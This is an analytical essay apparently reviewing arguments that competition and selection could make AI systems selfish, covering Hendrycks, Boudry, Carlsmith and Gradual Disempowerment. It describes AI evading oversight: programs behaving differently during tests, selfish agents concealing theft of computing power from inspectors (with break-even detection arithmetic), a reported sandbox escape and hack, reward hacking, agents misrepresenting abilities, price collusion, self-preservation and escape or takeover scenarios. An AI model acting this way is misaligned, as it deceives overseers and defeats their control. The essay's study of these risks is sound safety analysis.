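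The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because selection can explain how a trait spreads without explaining where the first variants came from. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 are honest and 100 are slightly selfish. Tests expose 90 of the selfish models, and the developer rejects them. The selfish share falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but the ten selfish models that remain are all good at hiding it. The tests have favoured hidden selfishness over open selfishness, but not over honesty. The ten would spread only if they had some advantage over the honest models, such as higher scores from cheating on tests of ability.

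Flax farmers once unintentionally bred a weed, false flax, to have seeds that were hard to separate from their crop's. They cleaned flax seed by winnowing, or tossing it in moving air to separate it from lighter and heavier material. False flax seeds that behaved like flax seeds in the air stayed with the crop, and farmers sowed them together the next year. Over many generations, the weed's seeds came to behave more like flax seeds in the air. The farmers controlled the sowing and didn't want the weed, but their winnowing test selected for weed seeds that could pass it. AI developers have an advantage over these farmers because they can keep changing their tests.

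Developers may also miss failures that no system is trying to hide. Müller and colleagues point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Over 100 million tasks, the expected number of disasters is about 100.

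Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but replies that breeders did this for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* mentions one of their nasty surprises, potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A farmer could throw those potatoes away, so the precedent is reassuring only for AI systems that people can still withdraw after discovering a fault.

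Boudry also denies that present language models really deceive anyone. In biology, a deceiver gains something that helps it or its genes spread. He argues that a model already in use gains no such benefit, because fooling a user doesn't affect whether it spreads. AI companies also retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception seems to lower a model's fitness, if it has any effect. But this holds only for deception that the companies detect, and training can reward flattery that human judges mistake for honesty.

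Boudry sees the "goals" of AI systems as narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the lasting drives of evolved animals. A model that nobody is using does nothing. One reader objected that agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods, and another mentioned the recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that a system without an animal's drives can do serious damage while pursuing a task, but not that selection had made those models selfish.

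### How domesticated AI could become feral

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that such evolution could begin through an accidental release, a deliberate contest, or some way nobody has thought of. Domingos imagines such a contest in Robotic Park, a walled jungle where an army leaves millions of robots to fight for control of a factory. The winners reproduce, and each generation is smarter and deadlier than the last.

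Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems could escape human control without undergoing blind evolution, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors. They ask why a superintelligence would leave its future to such a clumsy process. A superintelligence without rivals might avoid it. But competing superintelligences would face the same problem as Hendrycks's companies, since one that designed restrained successors could lose to one that did not. Even if they all planned their evolution perfectly, people would already have lost control of it.

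Boudry and Friederich came to *The Selfish Machine* with different views. In his summary of it, Boudry says that Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about evolution but still fears other AI catastrophes. *The Selfish Machine* claims only that nobody has made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish AI. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry goes further and calls this outcome unlikely even in a highly competitive race. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since *The Selfish Machine* admits that nobody can predict exactly which pressures will shape future systems.

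Boudry concedes more in his May 2026 essay, published in Quillette and on his own site. He now thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually become feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that incomplete attempts to eliminate such systems would favour the ones hardest to eliminate, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

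Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, moves AI research closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of having successors depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose. He compares the researchers to corn breeders.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that the comparison with breeding assumes too much central control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public, so a developer may select a model for obedience and users may then select it for evading filters or attacking computers. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes an ecosystem of machines and people in which every new model adds variation. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers were still breeding their crops, even though they had no central plan. He thinks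 that the varied preferences of many breeders make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. But farmers in different places all ended up with wheat that held on to its ripe grain, because grain that fell off was harder to harvest. Independent breeders who share a need can therefore produce the same trait, and users of AI may do so if they all want agents that work without supervision.

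The boundary between domesticated and feral systems can also be unclear. An agent that starts copies of itself with its owner's permission controls some of its own reproduction, even if the owner can cancel that permission. Rana and Singh argue that regulators will find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings hard to use until someone defines it with measurable thresholds.

If AI systems became feral, Boudry would expect a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he concedes that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them, and feral AI might do the same at first. How long those traits lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered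 copying, and digital generations could be very short. For Boudry's defence to work, the obedient systems must also stay obedient while people select them to defeat increasingly capable opponents.

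## What selection adds to the older argument

Instrumental convergence and selection can both lead to AI systems that are hard to switch off. Quillette quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of instrumental convergence: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that can plan might work this out on its first day and start guarding its off-switch. Selection could have a similar effect on robots that can't plan. If some robots have a switch that is awkward to reach, their owners will use it less often. If the manufacturer then bases each new model on the robots that have served longest, awkward switches will become common.

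Boudry considers selection the better-established mechanism. How much it adds depends on the cases where the two arguments lead to different predictions.

### Hendrycks's contrast with earlier accounts

An appendix to Hendrycks's paper contrasts his "evolutionary" view with an older one, which he calls the view that unreliable training causes misalignment. These are the main differences:

| | Older view, as he describes it | Evolutionary view |
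|---|---|---|
| What advanced AI resembles | An optimiser | A form of life |
| Which AI systems matter | One, in the leading laboratory's server room | Many, acting in the world |
| Intent | AI will intend to disempower people | AI can behave selfishly with or without intent |
| What AI systems tend towards | Power, by instrumental convergence | Spreading their information, by fitness convergence |
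| Taking a goal to extremes | AI will do this | Doing this can lower an AI's fitness |
| Misalignment | Any amount leads to doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| How people lose | An AI gets loose and suddenly wipes them out | They gradually become a second-class species |
| Remedy | One airtight technical solution | Several social and technical measures |

The table's summary of the older view leaves out some earlier work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions two exceptions. Bostrom warned in 2002 that evolution might erode people's core values, and in 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that training, like competitive economies and ecosystems, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Hendrycks says he is describing a cluster of beliefs, so these exceptions make his view less novel but don't refute it.

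He also claims that earlier accounts rely on "fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes". His example is a training flaw that makes an AI value the means to its goal as the goal itself. But instrumental convergence doesn't require this flaw. Omohundro's robot protects itself only as a means to playing chess. The older argument does require that developers give an AI the wrong goal, or fail to give it the right one. How robust that mechanism is depends on how often training goes wrong.

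Selection is robust in that some traits will spread whenever the Lewontin conditions hold. The conditions don't determine which traits spread, and to identify them Hendrycks borrows from the accounts he criticises. He cites Omohundro on self-preservation and Carlsmith on power-seeking when he lists traits that could spread. He also writes that many agents will preserve themselves because they can achieve their goals only while they keep functioning, which is the instrumental convergence argument.

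Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks replies that such an AI would not compete well against rivals that lack its senseless obsession. But the obsession need not slow it down. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025), Carlsmith compares the paperclip maker with a rival that wants to create happiness. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually use them for. Carlsmith borrows Christiano's term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for others. If the assumption holds, competition can't eliminate an AI for its goal, whether that goal is making paperclips or caring for people.

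Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. He imagines "locust-like" agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. One might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. If burning galaxies gives an advantage, only an agent that values growth for its own sake will take it, and Hendrycks's fitness convergence has a basis. Carlsmith also mentions more ordinary handicaps, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile human bodies.

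### Four cases

One AI might become far more capable than all others and have no rivals. Instrumental convergence would still give it reason to gather resources and avoid correction if its goals conflicted with what people want. Selection would give no prediction, because a population of one has no variation. Competition may have shaped the AI earlier, when it was one of several candidates, but would have stopped. The AI could restart it by making copies that came to differ from one another, but instrumental convergence suggests that a good planner would try to prevent this, since a copy with different goals would use resources for something else. Hendrycks thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely because he expects many useful AI systems to improve gradually. His argument has little relevance for someone who expects one system to pull far ahead.

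Selection can spread a behavior through a population of AI systems that don't plan. Suppose a company runs thousands of companion chatbots, and 1% of them happen to say a sad goodbye. Their users return slightly more often, so the company copies these chatbots 5% faster than the others in each round. After about 94 rounds, half of the chatbots say sad goodbyes. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect this, because none of the chatbots has a goal that the goodbye serves.

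Things that can't plan can still be very hard to control. Quillette gives the example of infectious diseases, and smallpox is the only human one that people have eradicated. But viruses make their own copies inside their hosts, whereas the company makes copies of its chatbots. The company can stop the sad goodbyes by changing an instruction, and the chatbots won't devise a way around the change. Selection without planning can therefore easily produce manipulative products, but it leads to loss of control only if people can no longer decide what gets copied.

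Suppose that 99% of AI agents do what people want and 1% are capable planners with other goals. By instrumental convergence, the misaligned agents have reason to seek power, though they may wait while the others could stop them. The well-aligned agents have similar reasons to gather resources for the people they serve, so instrumental convergence alone doesn't show that the misaligned share will grow. Selection can explain how it might grow. If the misaligned agents multiply 2% faster in each round, they reach half of the population after about 232 rounds. The most important thing selection adds is that a developer can't prevent this just by aligning all of its own agents.

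The result depends heavily on whether alignment is a continuing handicap. If making agents safe reduces their number by a tenth once, and both kinds then multiply equally fast, the well-aligned share falls from 99% to 98.9% and stays there. A permanent disadvantage of 2% would eventually reduce that share much more than a single loss of 10%. Research that reduces the continuing disadvantage of alignment would therefore weaken selection against it, even if the research itself were expensive.

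A well-aligned majority could also resist misaligned agents. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) compares frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is, to political coalitions that band together against whoever is taking over. If well-aligned agents began to block misaligned ones effectively when the misaligned share reached 5% of the population, that share would level off there.

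The subtlest difference between the two arguments concerns an agent that gives itself up so that its copies can spread. An operator might offer to delete an agent halfway through a job and use the computing power for two copies that will serve other customers. Under instrumental convergence, the agent has reason to refuse if it wants only to finish this job, but reason to accept if it wants customers in general to get good work. Selection favours acceptance in either case, provided that agents that accept leave more copies and the copies inherit the tendency to accept.

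Testing whether a single AI agent resists being switched off can miss the danger that selection creates. The agent may shut down without resisting even as its copies spread quickly through banks and hospitals, which may come to depend on them too much to remove them all. To look for this danger, an engineer would have to study the whole line of agents and what happens when people try to replace it.

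### Competitors, inheritance and time

An agent with no rivals or descendants can still conclude that it should avoid its off-switch. Selection takes many rounds of competition and requires the trait to pass from one round to the next. Hendrycks expects these rounds to become very short, because AI systems could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times per hour. At 1,000 rounds per hour, the misaligned agents in the example above would make up half the population after about 14 minutes.

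Selection, however, acts only when some versions succeed more than others, so a modification alone is not a round of selection. In a market, each round takes time because customers have to try the versions, notice a difference and choose. If they renew their contracts monthly, 232 rounds take more than 19 years. Rapid modification speeds up selection mainly when AI systems decide for themselves which versions to copy, and by then people have already given up much of their control.

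Selection may also favour traits that have little to do with power. Asked about competition after his talk, Carlsmith said that competitiveness is not a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* observes that almost all biological ecosystems contain many species with different strengths and weaknesses. AI systems could likewise settle into different roles, with cheap ones doing routine work and careful ones doing surgery. The selection argument assumes less about how AI systems think than instrumental convergence does, but its predictions about what they will do are less definite.

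The two arguments sometimes lead to opposite predictions. An agent that plans has reason to make sure its successors share its goals. Carlsmith suggests that agents which don't care about this could gain an advantage by saving the effort of ensuring it. Competition might then favour agents that are careless about preserving their goals. Such agents would be harder to predict and perhaps easier for people to retrain.

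The two arguments are more worrying when combined. Planning can produce the first power-seeking agents, which selection does not explain, and selection can then make them common. Hinton combines the arguments in this order, but the reverse is also possible. If people breed AI for cognitive capacity, as *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research predicts, competition over ability alone could produce agents clever enough to see why power is useful, without anyone selecting for selfishness.

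### Competition without selfish AI

Kulveit and colleagues keep the role of competition in this story but do not assume that the AI is selfish. In their account, people may lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because the institutions depend on human work and thought. The importance of that dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen what happens without it.

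In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies need workers, workers earn money, and companies make things that workers want to buy. If AI can do nearly all the work more cheaply, the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

Competition pushes companies in this direction even if their managers dislike it. Suppose two insurers have equally obedient AI systems, but one has its staff check every decision and takes a day to make an offer, while the other lets its AI make offers within a second. If customers prefer the faster insurer, the careful one must cut back its checks or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar race between countries. They add that people will invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to go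 back to relying on people.

States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government living on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. It would also have less to fear from a rebellion if obedient machines replaced soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

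If the state taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, this would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their work. People might even be much richer than today while AI systems made a growing share of the decisions, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI systems use them more profitably.

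Selection still has a role in this account, but it acts mainly on companies, states and ideas. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do. AI systems could spread ideas without people. An early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these entered the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could then make a model from a different company behave like Sydney. The persona had spread between models without anyone copying their weights. But it did little harm, and AI companies now usually train their products to avoid it.

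*Gradual Disempowerment* has an important advantage over Hendrycks's argument because its conclusion doesn't require AI systems to inherit selfish traits or markets to reward them. Competition between companies is also much easier to observe than evolution among AI agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that no single agent causes.

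The difficulty with the older argument is that obedient AI systems would still be under somebody's control. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard stops doing the guarding, but the parent's concern for the children still determines what the guard protects. Likewise, people could become useless as workers while AI systems earned money and fought wars on their behalf. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and problematic, but it shows that people could lose their jobs without losing control.

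Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough. They mention the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners had no completely loyal advisers who were as good at business as the entrepreneurs. Owners of well-aligned AI would have such advisers, and could ask them how to stay in control. Most people own little, though, so a more likely result of obedient AI might be that everyone except a few owners loses control.

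The process would also take time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Years of falling wages might lead to strikes, elections and new laws that interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But this would be hardest in the early years, when people still had most of their power.

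*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore makes the stronger case that competition could take away most people's influence. Its case that everyone would lose control is less convincing, because it has to explain why owners with capable, loyal AI systems could not use them to stay in control.

### How the remedies differ

A measure that helps with one of these dangers can leave another untouched or make it worse.

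| Measure | A single misaligned planner | Selection among many systems | Obedient AI that displaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer aligns its own AI | Enough if no other AI is as capable | Not enough, since rivals can spread | Little help |
| Limits on competition that bind everyone | More time for testing, but no change in the AI's goals | Weaker selection | Less pressure to hand over decisions |
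| One project builds all advanced AI | No rivals to stop it | No selection between developers | Power goes to whoever runs the project |
| Several rivals of similar strength | Rivals may contain it | Selection continues | Pressure to hand over decisions continues |

Whether one project is safer than several depends on what a single failure would do. Suppose that every project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI. With only one project, there is a 10% chance that the world's only advanced AI is misaligned. With ten independent projects, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned rises to about 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Ten projects are therefore much safer than one if nine aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, but much more dangerous if it can spread despite them. Because developers use similar methods, their failures would not be independent,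 so having many projects is less of a safeguard than these numbers suggest.

Hendrycks wants nations and companies to cooperate closely enough to eliminate competitive pressures. He also wants his coalition of AI systems to include members with different goals. The two proposals are compatible only if the systems keep different goals without competing hard.

Cooperation works best when every competitor would prefer a slower race. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that can make a deal because both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Nobody can make such a deal with a locust-like agent that values growth above everything, so people would have to prevent anyone from creating such agents or stop the agents from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of this control, though he also fears it could lead to totalitarian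 rule or stagnation.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest countering gradual disempowerment by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more profit it prevents, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that can bargain for people as fast as other AI systems, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Better alignment of individual systems could even speed it up, since owners will hand over more decisions to an AI they have good reason to trust.

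## Whether competition rewards selfishness or usefulness

Hendrycks expects competition to reward selfish AI systems, while his critics think it may well reward the ones that people find useful. The economist Tyler Cowen wanted a model that could show which to expect. In an April 2023 blog post replying to Hendrycks, *Does Natural Selection Favor AIs over Humans*, he complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions by verbal argument, even though evolutionary biology and economics have many models. He was not impressed by examples such as the dog that pushed children into the Seine, because he thought they were anomalous.

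Cowen asked for a model that accounts for two things. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some people might want ruthless assistants, but Cowen doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires, and he doubts that everyone else does. Second, people can offer AIs principal-agent contracts, which give a worker a reason to do a good job when the employer can't watch.

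Such a contract works best on an agent that is indifferent to risk and values a certain $100 exactly as much as an even chance of $200. A shop's owner could charge this agent a fixed fee and let it keep everything else the shop earns, so the agent would bear the whole cost of its own laziness. An agent that dislikes risk would want steadier pay, which weakens its reason to work. Cowen still expects it to do a fair amount of work, because people would stop investing in an agent that did nothing, and selection would remove it.

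The contract assumes that the AI values what the owner can pay. It also gives the AI its own money, which it could spend on computing power that no customer chose to give it. An arrangement meant to keep AI useful could therefore end its dependence on the customers whose approval Cowen's other feature relies on.

### A model of theft and detection

A small model shows how much depends on whether people catch selfish systems. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose honest AI agents keep their numbers steady, while a selfish variant takes computing power that belongs to others and uses it to run 10% more copies each round. Inspectors then delete every copy they catch. If p is the chance that they catch a given copy, the variant's numbers change each round by a factor of

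1.10 × (1 − p)

With a 5% chance of detection, the factor is 1.045, so the variant spreads, growing from 1% of the population to half in about 104 rounds. With a 10% chance, the factor is 0.99, and its numbers halve about every 69 rounds. The break-even chance of detection is about 9.1%, so inspectors can make theft a losing strategy even if they miss 90% of thieves in each round. If the gain from theft were 50% a round instead of 10%, they would have to catch more than a third of thieves each round.

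| Assumptions | Factor per round | Selfish variant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% detection | 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 | Spreads |
| 10% detection | 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 | Shrinks |
| Concealment costs 2 points of growth and cuts detection from 10% to 3% | 1.08 × 0.97 = 1.048 | Spreads |
| 5% detection, and departing customers cost 6 points of growth | 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988 | Shrinks |
| 10% detection, but independent income lets half of the caught copies survive | 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 | Spreads |

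Concealment can make inspection look more successful than it is. Suppose that, with the costs and benefits in the table, ten of 1,000 selfish agents hide what they do. As inspectors gradually remove the other 990, the total number of selfish agents falls to about 700 by round 54, so the inspectors' figures would improve steadily for the first fifty rounds. The total then rises as the hidden agents multiply, reaching about 1,400 by round 100.

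The formula leaves out an advantage that inspectors have over software. Copies of a program are identical, so catching one can identify the rest. Suppose a hundred copies are running, inspectors have a 1% chance per round of catching each one, and they delete all hundred as soon as they catch any. The copies then have a 37% chance of surviving one round and less than a 1% chance of surviving five. This works only if the owner is willing to switch off a hundred agents because of what one of them did, and if the other copies are easy to recognise.

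If some customers notice the theft and leave, the selfish variant can shrink even when inspectors rarely catch it. Customers can also help honest agents grow. If their recommendations made honest agents grow by 5% a round, a selfish variant growing by 4.5% would make up a shrinking share of the market. The website Human Progress argues that companies today have a reason to supply safe and accurate AI because consumers want it. But customers react only to harm that they notice and mind, so an agent that takes computing power from a hospital may still look like a bargain to the customer it works for.

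An agent with its own income, perhaps from trading or from selling services to other AI agents, would be much harder to suppress. Customers who disapproved of it could not slow its growth, and it could pay to run somewhere else after inspectors found it. If half of the caught copies survive, the break-even detection rate doubles to about 18%. If all of them survive, the variant grows by 10% a round no matter how often people catch it. Hendrycks's pessimism fits such a self-funding agent better than Cowen's optimism, which fits cases where people pay for AI systems and can delete them.

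The break-even rate is an example of the kind of measurable threshold that Rana and Singh want regulators to have. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. But a break-even rate would be difficult to estimate for real agents. Regulators would need to know how much an agent gains by misbehaving and how often it gets away with it, and undetected cases go unrecorded.

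### Why cooperation might leave people out

An agent can also gain by helping others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to help each other but not people, and he gives a separate reason for each of the main ways that helping evolves.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. In the standard model, the helper gives up c, the recipient gains b, and the two meet again with probability w. Cooperation can last if wb > c. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three. If the recipient gains less than 1, cooperation can't last even if they are certain to meet again. Hendrycks expects that once AI systems are far more capable than people, they will gain less from our help than they give up by helping us. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

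Unlike ravens, however, people own power stations. What they can offer an AI depends on what they control as well as how clever they are, just as a landlord can collect rent from a much more intelligent tenant. Reciprocity could therefore last as long as people own the data centres and can enforce their ownership. It would help them keep control they already have, but not regain it once lost.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. In a simple version, individuals help only those with a good enough record of helping others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, write that this strategy can resist free riders if qb > c, where q is the probability of knowing the other party's record, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is what the helper gives up. But free riders can return if individuals who help everybody become common, because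 those individuals never penalise them. Customers can weaken a market for AI in the same way if they keep buying from a company whose agents cheat other people, because the company then doesn't lose business over its bad reputation.

Hendrycks thinks people would have too little to offer for reputation to protect them. But AI systems might still judge each other partly by how they treat people, just as most of us think worse of someone who is cruel to dogs, even if the dogs can do nothing about it. This protection would be fragile, since few of us judge a neighbour for eating pork.

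Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes, including any gene for helping. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains and c is the number the helper loses. Suppose a gazelle that warns its full sister about a lion loses one offspring on average, and the sister gains three. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, and selection favours the warning.

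Hendrycks states this rule backwards. He writes that kin selection "only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", which would mean that the gazelle stays silent. Taken literally, his version also suggests that AI systems will make sacrifices for people, because their relatedness to people is about zero and any real cost gives a ratio above zero. Under Hamilton's actual rule, kin selection never favours a sacrifice when relatedness is zero. Hendrycks draws the same conclusion, so the error doesn't damage his argument. Between two copies of one model in a mixed population, relatedness would be close to 1, and selection would favour helping whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, provided that the help led to more copies.

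Group selection can favour self-sacrifice if cooperative groups defeat uncooperative ones. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks replies that a group of people and AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone unless the people contributed something. Competition between groups can also make their members crueller to outsiders, as with warring bands of chimpanzees.

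Only people and their organisations can currently own property or sign contracts, so people contribute something that AI systems can't replace. A company consisting entirely of AI couldn't legally compete. This is another reason for Hendrycks's proposal to withhold rights from AI systems, because every successful group would then legally need people even after their work had lost its value.

### What evolved in simulations

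Software can evolve to pass a test without understanding it, like the weed false flax. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria discovered this by accident. He was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

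Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that his test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, and they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying during the test. He then made the test inputs as varied as the ordinary ones, but the programs got round this by performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

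This is good evidence that selection can make programs behave differently in tests than in use. But the conditions favoured this result, because the programs copied themselves, faster copying was always an advantage, and Ofria ran the same test on every mutant. AI developers would make a similar mistake if they used a fixed set of safety tests and built each new model from one that had passed.

Lehman and colleagues also describe programs that passed tests of usefulness without being useful. An evolutionary system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the researchers tested whether the repaired program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and all its rivals. In both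 cases the researchers could correct the test once they saw what the programs were doing.

Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a game in which recipients received double what donors gave up. Each agent started with 10 units. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice and wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

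Under the same rule for survival, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally became more generous over the generations, those based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change. Claude's agents failed to build up cooperation in two of their five runs. Success apparently depended on small differences at the start, since average donations in the first generation were 44% and 47% in the failed runs and 50% to 54% in the successful ones.

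Some of the change may not have come from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a bias in how each model rewrites strategies could explain part of the trend. Such a bias would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The agents also knew the rules and were told to finish with as much as possible, so they could plan. They cooperated only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would cooperate with people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents of different firms could cooperate by fixing prices.

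In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied a harsher kind of competition, on a grid where every action used energy and agents without energy died. The researchers did not tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that one agent could kill another to get its energy. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Five other models never attacked, and one of these, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

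When the instructions also told agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier aggression may have reflected genuine survival instincts. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was continuing a familiar kind of story and the extra sentence suggested a different one. The evidence is also weak, because all the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials of each kind. If so, a difference as large as five attacks versus one would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

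In another test, agents had to cross a deadly poison zone to fetch treasure. GPT-4o went ahead in only 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival habits from human writing. Their simulation provides little evidence about whether competition would spread those habits, because they describe no way for offspring to inherit a stronger or weaker tendency to attack. But it suggests that some AI agents would already be self-protective when selection began.

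### A market that bred useless agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that includes inheritance and prevents the agents from planning. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. The experimenters replaced agents that went bankrupt with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten versions of a successful agent's prompt. No agent knew how the market paid, received any feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

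Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, as well as a neutral version in which they removed two agents at random each round and agents neither earned nor paid anything.

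| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The market that charged for tokens made its agents nearly useless, although nothing in it rewarded wrong answers. The model calculates more accurately when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers made them less accurate. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

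In the neutral version, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful. As much as half of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore have come from the rewriting. In the market that charged for tokens, selection was strong enough to overcome any such tendency.

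Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, unhelpful agents to selfish ones in Hendrycks's sense. The comparison is fair, since these agents spread at their customers' expense, but they didn't seize anything or resist removal. They spread because the imaginary customers paid for every answer without checking it. Based on the averages in the table, customers would have had to check about two thirds of the answers, and impose the 500-unit fine on wrong ones, before careful agents did better than quick ones. Competition rewarded usefulness only where somebody measured it, which may be expensive to do.

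Pilgrim and colleagues also summarise experiments in which competition led to dishonesty or other harm. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions, and the agents learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. El and Zou (2025) trained models to win an audience's approval, and harmful behaviour increased. In an experiment by Tian (2026), two agents coordinated their prices with guidance from another language model. Individual learning and training drove these changes, not the replacement of some agents by the descendants of others. The experiments still support Hendrycks's claim that competition can reward an AI for seeming useful. The arithmetic market doesn't show this, because its agents didn't pretend to be accurate.

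### Biologists on competition and merger

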